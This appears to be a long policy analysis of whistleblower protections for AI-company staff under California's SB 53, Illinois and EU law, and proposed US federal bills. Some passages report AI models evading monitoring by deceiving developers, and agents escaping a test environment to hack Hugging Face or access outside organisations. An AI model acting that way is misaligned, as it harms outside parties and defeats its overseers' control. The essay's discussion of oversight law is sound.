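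The four features better explain why false accusations succeed than why people make them. Swanner and colleagues' experiment suggests that the incentive itself encourages people to make false accusations, and the SEC could be receiving many fabricated tips that its investigators reject. Paying only after a successful case, as England did, discourages false accusations only if they usually fail.

Many American states try to defeat false cases by requiring other evidence to support an accomplice's testimony, according to *No One Else Was in the Room Where It Happened*. That could protect a defendant from a liar who works alone, such as Waller. It would not have saved Kidden if the courts had accepted a second gang member's testimony as the supporting evidence. The supporting evidence has to come from a source the informant could not have influenced, such as a bank's record of a payment.

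## California's SB 53: protection for AI employees without a reward

An AI developer's test logs can settle a dispute about a safety test, but the developer controls the logs, and officials may not know which ones to ask for until an employee tells them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some employees who come forward with such information but does not pay them for it.

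The law also gives employees more violations to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

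These duties help the engineer in the earlier example, whose company had promised to test every new model's ability to break into computer networks. If the company is a large frontier developer and made the promise in its published plan, skipping the test now breaks state law.

### Who can report what

SB 53 leaves in place an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report violations of state or federal law. That includes violations of SB 53, so the older law protects any employee of an AI developer who reports one. SB 53 adds section 1107.1, which also protects reports of a danger that breaks no law, but only by "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

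Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

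It is unclear how many employees this makes "covered". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, a security engineer who wants to report a danger can't be sure of being covered.

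The two sections differ in other ways too.

| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What she can report | A violation of any state or federal law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
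| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | None stated |
| Protection for relatives with the same employer | Yes | None stated |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000, paid to the employee | None stated |

The trade-secret exception could make reports harder to check. According to the text on FindLaw, section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade-secret confidentiality. A developer might well claim that its test results are trade secrets. An employee outside the covered group might then describe a problem from memory instead of attaching the records that would let an official confirm it.

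Neither section covers contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee.

### Reasonable belief and good faith

Under both sections, an employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation or, if she is a covered employee, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This standard would probably protect the engineer who could not open the folder, but not if she had invented the accusation.

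It is less clear whether the law protects her in the version where she exaggerates. She knows that the company stopped the test after 40 of 100 tasks, but writes that it did no testing. If stopping early broke the company's published plan, she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, although not the one she described. As written, the law could protect her despite the false statement. SB 53 itself has no penalty for an employee who knowingly makes a false report.

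Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use this channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or violation, so she must be sincere but does not need good grounds. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

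The Institute for Law & AI points out a gap between the two tests. A covered employee who sincerely suspects that a test result is wrong, but lacks enough evidence for reasonable cause, may use the anonymous channel. But if her manager works out who she is and fires her, she has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1. The Institute thinks companies will often be able to identify reporters, particularly if few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

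This gap weakens the internal channel, which is the part of the law best suited to correcting honest errors. An internal investigator could open the folder that the engineer could not, find the contractor's results and tell her in the next monthly update, before she took an accusation outside the company. But she has less reason to raise an early doubt if the law protects her only once that doubt has become a reasonable belief. Protecting good-faith reports made through the internal channel would close the gap without changing the test for reports to the government.

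### Where a report goes

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. She does not have to report internally first. SB 53 does not expressly protect her if she tells a journalist or the public, even in an emergency.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The answer should make little difference, because the US Attorney General is presumably a federal authority anyway. Whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority matters more, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI consider that uncertain.

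The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on the list of recipients for employees' reports of danger that involve no violation of law. An employee can tell the office that her employer failed to report an incident, because that failure violates the law. She may be unprotected if she tells it only that a model is dangerous.

The Institute also says that the external channels do not guarantee confidentiality. This is too strong for the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which is open to covered employees. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public-records requests, which protects a wrongly accused company as well as the employee.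 But the Attorney General can share these reports with the legislature, the Governor, federal officials or other state agencies.

Officials may then be unable to do much. The Attorney General can sue if a report reveals a violation. But if it reveals only a danger, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, according to the Institute. An SEC tip can lead to subpoenas that expose a mistake or a lie, but it is less certain that anyone would investigate a report of a catastrophic risk thoroughly enough to expose one.

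### What happens if a company retaliates

Suppose a developer dismisses a covered employee two weeks after her report and says she had missed deadlines. Under section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Written warnings from before the report would help the company prove this, but vague complaints that her manager wrote down afterwards would not.

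California applies its own, similar rule on burden of proof to claims under the older law. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* that this rule governs those claims, not a federal test from 1973, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide for employers.

A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This could spare a Californian a long wait like that of Heinisch, the German nurse who had to take her case to the European Court of Human Rights. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees.

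The $10,000 penalty is unlikely to deter a large developer. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for that category, takes in that much in about ten minutes. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, calls the amount insufficient because many of them earn mid-to-high six figures. The penalty is also only for violations of section 1102.5, so a covered employee who reported a danger but no legal violation may not be entitled to it.

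The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. The Institute for Law & AI expects that employees who sue over retaliation will be entitled to damages. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts expensive disputes over what employees can recover.

### Fewer reasons to lie, but not none

If the Attorney General wins a $1 million penalty because of an employee's report, SB 53 gives the employee none of it, so inventing a violation earns no reward. An employee who invents one can still hope to hurt the company or, like many students in the Hamburg experiment, save his own job. If the company wants to dismiss him for another reason before it has exposed the lie, it has to meet a demanding standard of proof.

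Without a reward, an honest insider also has to bear any losses that the law doesn't cover. Suppose she stands to lose $400,000 by reporting, and the law would let her recover 80% of it. She would still expect to lose $80,000, so under SB 53 she would report only if doing the right thing were worth that much to her.

The threshold for catastrophic risk gives people with true concerns a reason to exaggerate them. A danger counts only if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

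### A risk of 30 to 80 casualties

This example is an inference from the statute's wording, which no court appears to have tested. A covered employee believes a new model could help a criminal release a toxic chemical in an office building. She estimates that the attack would kill or seriously injure 30 to 80 people. Her employer has followed its published plan, so she has no violation to report, and her protection depends entirely on whether the danger she sees is a catastrophic risk under the statute.

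If every number in her range is equally likely, an attack has a 59% chance of harming more than 50 people. If she also thinks the attack has a 5% chance of happening, the overall chance of more than 50 casualties is about 3%. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" but does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. One judge might easily decide that a 3% chance of so many casualties is enough, while another might say that she was describing an unlikely attack that could well harm 50 or fewer people.

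She can report the full range and accept that uncertainty. She can write that the attack could harm "as many as 80 people", which is true but hides the lower estimates. She can exaggerate and claim that it would harm at least 60, or she can say nothing.

Suppose she thinks an accurate report has a 60% chance of qualifying for protection and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance if nobody exposes the exaggeration. With $400,000 at stake, the extra 30 percentage points are worth $120,000 to her. If she would lose all protection once exposed, exaggerating has the higher expected value if the chance of exposure is below one in three.

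A colleague who estimates 10 to 40 casualties from another danger is more tempted to exaggerate. His whole range is below the threshold, so an accurate report might give him only a 5% chance of protection. On the same assumptions, he would be better off exaggerating unless the chance of exposure was above 94%. But he would have to tell a bigger lie, and his emails and spreadsheets might reveal it.

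People who assess risks for a living usually write down their estimates, so silence may be the more common response. The Institute for Law & AI worries about this chilling effect. It says the law implies that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report to the government. That is roughly right, although a risk of 49 deaths and two serious injuries would qualify.

Other parts of the definition create the same temptation. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count as autonomous, so an employee may play down the human's role. If a model could harm hundreds of people through many small accidents, she may describe them as one incident.

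Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act has no monetary threshold for protection. The SEC's $1 million threshold determines only whether a whistleblower can be paid. An employee just below California's threshold may lose her protection, which could matter more to her than a reward.

An investigator can reduce the harm by asking the employee for her range, the probability she attaches to it and the calculations behind both. The employee could also avoid the problem by finding a related violation, such as a misleading public statement about the danger, because violations have no casualty threshold. But SB 53 excuses company statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a false statement may not be a violation.

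### Is the coverage too narrow?

The main argument for protecting reports of danger only when they come from covered employees is that these employees know more. The Institute for Law & AI, which criticises much of the law, accepts that people responsible for dealing with safety incidents are often best placed to assess risks, and expects the limit to produce better-informed reports. A salesperson who hears an alarming rumour about a model cannot easily tell whether it is true, whereas a member of the safety team can look at the test results.

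That argument does not justify leaving out contractors who test models. In False Claims Act suits, contractors' claims settled only about half as often as employees', but those contractors may have known much less about the alleged fraud than a red-teamer knows about a model she was hired to attack.

Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions shortly before they passed the bill. The Assembly committee lists this among the changes made to answer opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Legislators did broaden the protections in one way during the year, by lowering the threshold from the more than 100 deaths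 given in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

"Illusion" fairly describes the protection the law offers outside evaluators. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, explains that a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, about a danger. The word is too harsh for the protection employees get, because SB 53 created new legal duties and the older law protects any employee who reports a breach of them.

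Luskin argues that the definitions will make the protections "all but unusable". She is right that a catastrophic risk is hard to establish, but she understates how much the belief standard helps employees. An employee has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe such a risk existed, not that more than 50 people would be hurt.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. Like California's, these laws centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). For whistleblowers, New York's general employment law may matter more than its AI law, the RAISE Act. The Institute for Law & AI says the employment law protects contractors as well as employees and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person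 could suffer significant harm.

Under that rule, the employee who estimated 30 to 80 casualties would not need to worry about the 50-casualty threshold. She might still exaggerate to get officials' attention, but she would not need to do so to protect her job. California could copy this rule for whistleblowers and keep the higher threshold for companies' duties.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a covered employee as California's law, the same two tests for what the employee must believe, and the same internal reporting channel. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act also lets covered employees report danger to the state's emergency management agency, which receives companies' incident reports.

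Illinois left out much of what makes California's protection enforceable, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. The Illinois Act's whistleblower section has no rule on burden of proof and doesn't provide for court orders to stop retaliation or for legal fees, and the Act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. Employees who report violations can turn to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law amends to cover good-faith reports, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It is less clear what an employee who reported a danger but no violation could do if her employer dismissed her.

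The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court might correct the mistake, but a cautious employee may not want to rely on that.

Illinois does more than California to provide independent evidence. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it the materials it needs to check whether they followed their safety plans. An auditor could find the February test results in the contractor's folder, or confirm that they never existed, without relying on the engineer. The whistleblower protections start a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, when Illinois will not yet require developers to have a safety plan. An employee who reports a skipped test in 2027 may therefore not be reporting a violation of the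 Illinois Act.

### The first year

There is no public count of employee reports under SB 53, and no retaliation suit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public. This could mean developers are obeying the law, employees do not trust it, or reports remain confidential as intended.

Employees had little confidence in the government when the law passed. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier AI company doubted that officials would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people answered. They also report that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert, who could help it recognise real dangers and mistaken reports.

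Official guidance arrived slowly. The Office of Emergency Services at first provided only interim contact details for incident reports, according to Gray and Noveroske, writing for the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend improvements, including wider incident reporting and mandatory independent checks, by 16 November. The state had not released the recommendations when *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) described the order that month.

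It is also uncertain which companies the law covers. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Anthropic was not on that list, although the Assembly committee had called it a frontier developer months earlier. The list has probably grown as companies have trained larger models, but companies often keep their training compute secret. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still left open which companies to include. Illinois should partly settle the question in 2027, when it must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

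In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it.

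On the state's reading, an employee who told the Attorney General that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to report the hack would have been wrong. She might still have been protected if she had reasonable cause to think that SB 53 required a report. The older law might also have protected her if she reasonably believed that the hack broke a computer-crime law. The state's decision could make it harder for the next employee to argue that she had reasonable cause to think a report was required, because she would have more reason to know which incidents SB 53 covers.

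From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals for the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These totals will exclude concerns that employees raised only inside their companies or with federal authorities. The law does not require the Attorney General to count reports from other staff or to publish how many reports proved true. If only a few people have reported, even a breakdown by company or type of danger could identify them, so the first annual report may contain little more than a total.

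## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

SB 53 generally doesn't protect a contractor who tests models for a Californian developer, but she would be protected if she did the same work in Dublin. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or the Whistleblower Directive, requires all 27 member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. This protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. The Directive offers no reward, and it is stricter than SB 53 with people who lie.

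### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, former staff and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Employers must not retaliate against people who help a whistleblower report, against colleagues or relatives who could be harmed at work, or against a company the whistleblower owns or works for. An AI developer could not lawfully cancel its contract with a freelance red-teamer's consultancy to punish her for reporting a breach.

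Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and tell the reporter within three months what they have done or plan to do. They must open the channel to their own workers but do not have to open it to contractors. A contractor with a mistaken concern may therefore have no official way to raise it with the company before going to an authority.

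Whistleblowers don't have to use the internal channel first. They can go straight to a national authority or to an EU body such as the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

The conditions for going public are tighter. The Directive protects someone who tells the press or the public if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally three months. She can also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation. SB 53 has no such exception. The Directive's exception for danger gives her a reason to describe a slow-moving problem as an emergency, although she would still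 need reasonable grounds for doing so.

### When the AI Act came within the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). It took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the AI Act that July but did not change Article 87 or its start date.

The amendment did postpone the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Someone who reports a company today for breaking those rules is therefore reporting a breach of duties that do not yet apply. She may keep her protection if she reasonably believed the rules already applied, but a compliance officer would find that harder to argue than a warehouse worker would.

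People who reported problems with AI before August 2026 had partial protection. In their 2025 guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch point out that the Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. It would probably have protected someone who reported that a chatbot had leaked medical records, but it might not have protected someone who reported that a developer had skipped a safety evaluation.

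The AI Office nevertheless opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). For more than eight months, the Office invited people to report AI Act breaches even though the law might not protect them. The Commission acknowledged this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, and relied on encryption and confidentiality in the meantime.

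### One report, four versions

Suppose a security contractor in Dublin works for a large AI developer. She tells the AI Office that in March the developer switched off the alarm that warns when someone copies the weights of its most capable model, and that the alarm is still off. One example Koivula and Koch give of a breach that an employee could report is inadequate cybersecurity for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

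Her report may be true. It may be an honest error, if the company moved the alarm in March to a new system that she cannot see. She may be exaggerating, if she knows that the alarm was off for one weekend but reports several months. Or she may be able to see that the alarm is working and have invented the story because she expects to lose her contract.

| | Honest error | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
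|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Yes, if her grounds were reasonable | Doubtful | No |
| If she loses her contract | The company must justify it | The company must justify it or show that she knew | The company must justify it or show that she knew |
| Penalty for the report | None | Likely, if someone proves that she knew | Yes, if someone proves that she knew |
| Compensation for the company | Generally none from her | For damage that the false part caused | Yes |

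The first row follows from Article 6. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, she keeps this protection if she makes an "honest mistake". She can report a reasonable suspicion without positive evidence, but not "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". The contractor probably qualifies if she saw the alarm vanish from her screen and nobody could tell her why, but probably not if she only overheard a joke about it at lunch.

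The Directive treats exaggeration more strictly than SB 53, which may protect an employee who overstates a real violation. Article 6 requires reasonable grounds to believe that the reported information is true, and the contractor who said the alarm had been off since March knew it had been off only for a weekend. The recitals also deny protection to people who knowingly report "misleading" information, as most exaggeration is. It is less clear whether she would lose protection for the whole report or only for the false part. A court might hesitate to deny her all protection if turning the alarm off for a weekend was itself a breach.

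Her motive doesn't matter in any version. If the alarm really was off, she keeps her protection even if she reported it only to save her contract.

The burden of proof is more of a problem. If the company drops her, she only has to show that she made the report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, an employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The European rule helps honest reporters, because the company holds most of the evidence of its reasons, but it also helps a liar until the company can prove what she knew. In this case, the best evidence might be a log showing that she opened the alarm's status page an hour before she wrote to the AI Office.

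A recital narrows this slightly by requiring initial evidence that she reported "in accordance with" the Directive, which could include some sign that her belief was reasonable. The Directive's protection is therefore much narrower than the rule in the Hamburg experiment that protected anyone who filed a report. Under that rule, most weak employees were willing to lie. The size of the difference depends on how often employers can expose a lie.

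Member states must also have "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and must provide for compensation for the resulting damage. They can otherwise treat whistleblowers more generously than the Directive requires, but they cannot drop this rule. SB 53 has no equivalent. Each country chooses its own penalties, so the contractor could face a heavier penalty for the same lie in one member state than in another. According to the recitals, penalties should not be so heavy that they deter honest reporters.

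An innocent company also has some protection. National authorities must keep its identity confidential while they investigate, and it has the right to be presumed innocent, to be heard and to see its file. These protections should limit the harm from any false report, including an honest error, for which the company generally cannot sue the reporter.

### How the AI Office could check the claim

The Directive requires national authorities to follow up reports diligently, which includes assessing whether the allegations are accurate. They must normally reply to the whistleblower within three months, or six in justified cases, and share the final outcome of any investigation. Member states can let authorities close repetitive reports that add nothing new. A similar rule would suit the SEC, which has received many tips from two filers.

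These duties do not bind the AI Office, because the Directive imposes them on "competent authorities", which it defines as national authorities. The Office has set itself similar deadlines, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

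The contractor has the same protection from retaliation whether she reports to the AI Office or to a national authority. Three months of silence from a national authority could entitle her to go public, but it is uncertain whether the same silence from the AI Office would. Koivula and Koch expected in 2025 that people would get the strongest protection by reporting to national authorities, which could pass cases on to Brussels. At that time Ireland had not named a regulator to receive reports about AI.

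The tool is well suited to correcting mistakes. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An official could ask the contractor how she knows the alarm is off, and whether the company has recently changed its monitoring systems. The Commission gives no figures there on how many people have used it. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, which does not allow anonymous complaints, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

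The contractor can also do some checking herself. The Directive shields reporters from liability for obtaining information unless they commit a separate crime to get it. The recitals' examples of protected conduct are looking at files she does not normally use and copying documents in breach of her contract. She could open the new system's records if her login allowed it, but hacking into them could still be a crime. She can disclose trade secrets if she reasonably believes she must do so to reveal the breach, and a non-disclosure agreement cannot take that right away. This makes it easier to send the records themselves than under California's general whistleblower law, which has an exception for trade secrets.

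The AI Office can then ask the company for its account. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the July amendment, its staff can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question employees, but only when enforcing the rules on AI systems, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model. The contractor's complaint is about the security of the model itself, so the Office would have to use its separate powers over models, and much of the evidence might come from logs that the accused company had selected.

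It may also be understaffed. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 staff. That could be enough to handle a few detailed reports a month, but far too few if thousands of people use the tool.

### What European figures could show about false reports

Member states that hold the figures centrally must tell the Commission each year how many reports their authorities received, what investigations and outcomes followed, and how much money was lost or recovered. They do not have to say how many reports were mistaken, exaggerated or invented, so even complete figures would have the same weakness as the SEC's statistics. Counting the people penalised for knowingly false reports would help a little, but it would miss those whose lies could not be proved.

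The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, wants governments to systematically collect and publish data on reports and their outcomes. On visits to five countries, it found stronger reporting channels but major gaps in practice (*Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*).

The Commission's evaluation of the Directive was due by 17 December 2025, but the Commission was still collecting answers to a public questionnaire until 22 April 2026, according to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). Many national laws are also too new to have produced much evidence. Only four countries passed one by the 2021 deadline, and Estonia and Poland were three years late, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. All 27 member states now have a law, but Whistleblowing Monitor's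 *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considered none fully compliant in April.

### Why the EU does not pay whistleblowers

The EU gave no reason in the Directive for leaving out rewards. The closest it came was a recital that excludes registered informants, such as people a customs authority pays for information, because they use separate procedures that guarantee their anonymity. That exclusion would not obviously apply to a whistleblower who used the ordinary channels and later received a payment. Member states appear free to offer such payments, since the Directive sets only minimum standards.

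The Directive's recitals suggest why European legislators might not want to reward whistleblowers. They present reporting as an exercise of the right to free expression by people who need protection because they depend on their employer. On this view, the state owes a whistleblower full compensation for her losses, which the Directive requires, but not a profit. European opponents of rewards can also point to the British regulators' warning about opportunists, and to the lack of a common penalty for lying. Buccirossi and colleagues found that the right reward depends on that penalty, so a single EU-wide reward might be safe in a country that punished lying severely but too large in one that did not.

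The best counterargument is that good protection makes rewards cheaper and less likely to attract false reports. In the earlier example, the honest insider needed a reward of $800,000, while fabrication became worthwhile at $380,000 if 10% of false reports succeeded. If European protection allowed her to recover 80% of her losses, she would need only $160,000, so a reward between $160,000 and $380,000 would attract her without making fabrication worthwhile.

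This works only if the reward is small. A percentage of a large AI Act fine could be worth millions, far above the safe range in this example, so a European scheme would probably need a cap. It also depends on courts fully compensating whistleblowers for their losses. Where national protection is weak, honest insiders still risk heavy losses, and a capped reward might attract mainly people with little to lose.

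### Gaps for people who work on AI

The AI Act, as adopted, does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Much of what worries safety researchers happens at that stage. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations exposed the problem in the summer of 2026. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report). The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A lawyer could argue that an agent's attack on a real company counts as such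 testing, or that it does not because nobody planned a test.

This uncertainty may help an employee in Dublin who reported one of these incidents. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covers her information. If specialists cannot agree on whether it does, a court could hardly call her view unreasonable. That would change if the courts ruled that the Directive does not cover such information.

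The Directive gives less protection to an employee who knows of a danger that breaks no rule. It protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without technically breaking it, but has no equivalent of SB 53's protection for certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. The employee might be tempted to present the danger as a breach, much as a Californian might raise her estimate of casualties to exceed SB 53's threshold of 50. But the Directive has no minimum number of casualties, so someone who has found a breach doesn't need to exaggerate the harm to gain protection.

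National security is another gap. The Directive does not override rules on classified information or cover certain breaches in defence procurement. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who adapts a model for an army may have no protected way to report that the model failed a test, even if the civilian version failed the same test.

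For many AI employees, the Directive's largest gap is geographical. Citizenship does not matter, so an American working in Paris can qualify, but according to Koivula and Koch, EU law must govern the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can send documents to the AI Office, which may use them to investigate her employer, but the Directive would probably not help her if the company dismissed her. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of state and federal law, not of the EU's AI Act. Unless the same conduct also broke an American law, she could be unprotected in both the EU and the United States even if her report was accurate.

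## US federal proposals: protecting AI employees and paying for tips on chip smuggling

Federal law protects American railway and food-factory workers from retaliation for reporting safety violations. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI companies, so their staff rely mainly on state laws, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI. Several bills would give these workers federal protection, and another would pay people who report the smuggling of AI chips. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

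### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced this bill (S.1792) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and independent contractors for reporting any of three things:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
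- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

The bill uses a reasonable-belief standard and has no separate rule on knowingly false reports. Someone who lies would still struggle to qualify, because he would have no reasonable belief and because the bill protects only "lawful" acts, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is illegal. The engineer who knows that her company ran 40 of 100 planned tests but tells a federal regulator that it ran none might therefore not be protected by the bill, though SB 53 could protect her.

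The federal bill's danger test has no minimum number of casualties. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose new model can plan cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the model's test results. The company may not have broken any law, and the damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the federal bill would probably protect an employee who told the government.

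Bullock and Arnold expect the word "specific" to exclude highly speculative fears. The employee in the earlier example who foresaw 30 to 80 casualties would then have no reason to inflate the number, but she might be tempted to overstate how sure she was that an attack would happen.

The bill's words about a failure to respond create a different problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This somewhat overstates the burden, since she would need only a reasonable belief on both points. But an employee often knows more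 about a danger than about what executives have done about it, so she is more likely to make an honest mistake if she has to allege that they did nothing.

The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. Skipping a test that a company promised in its published safety plan breaks California law, so to get federal protection, an engineer who reported it would have to claim that the company had responded inadequately to a serious danger. That gives her a reason to exaggerate the danger. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws, which would remove this incentive.

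### Remedies and evidence

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs.

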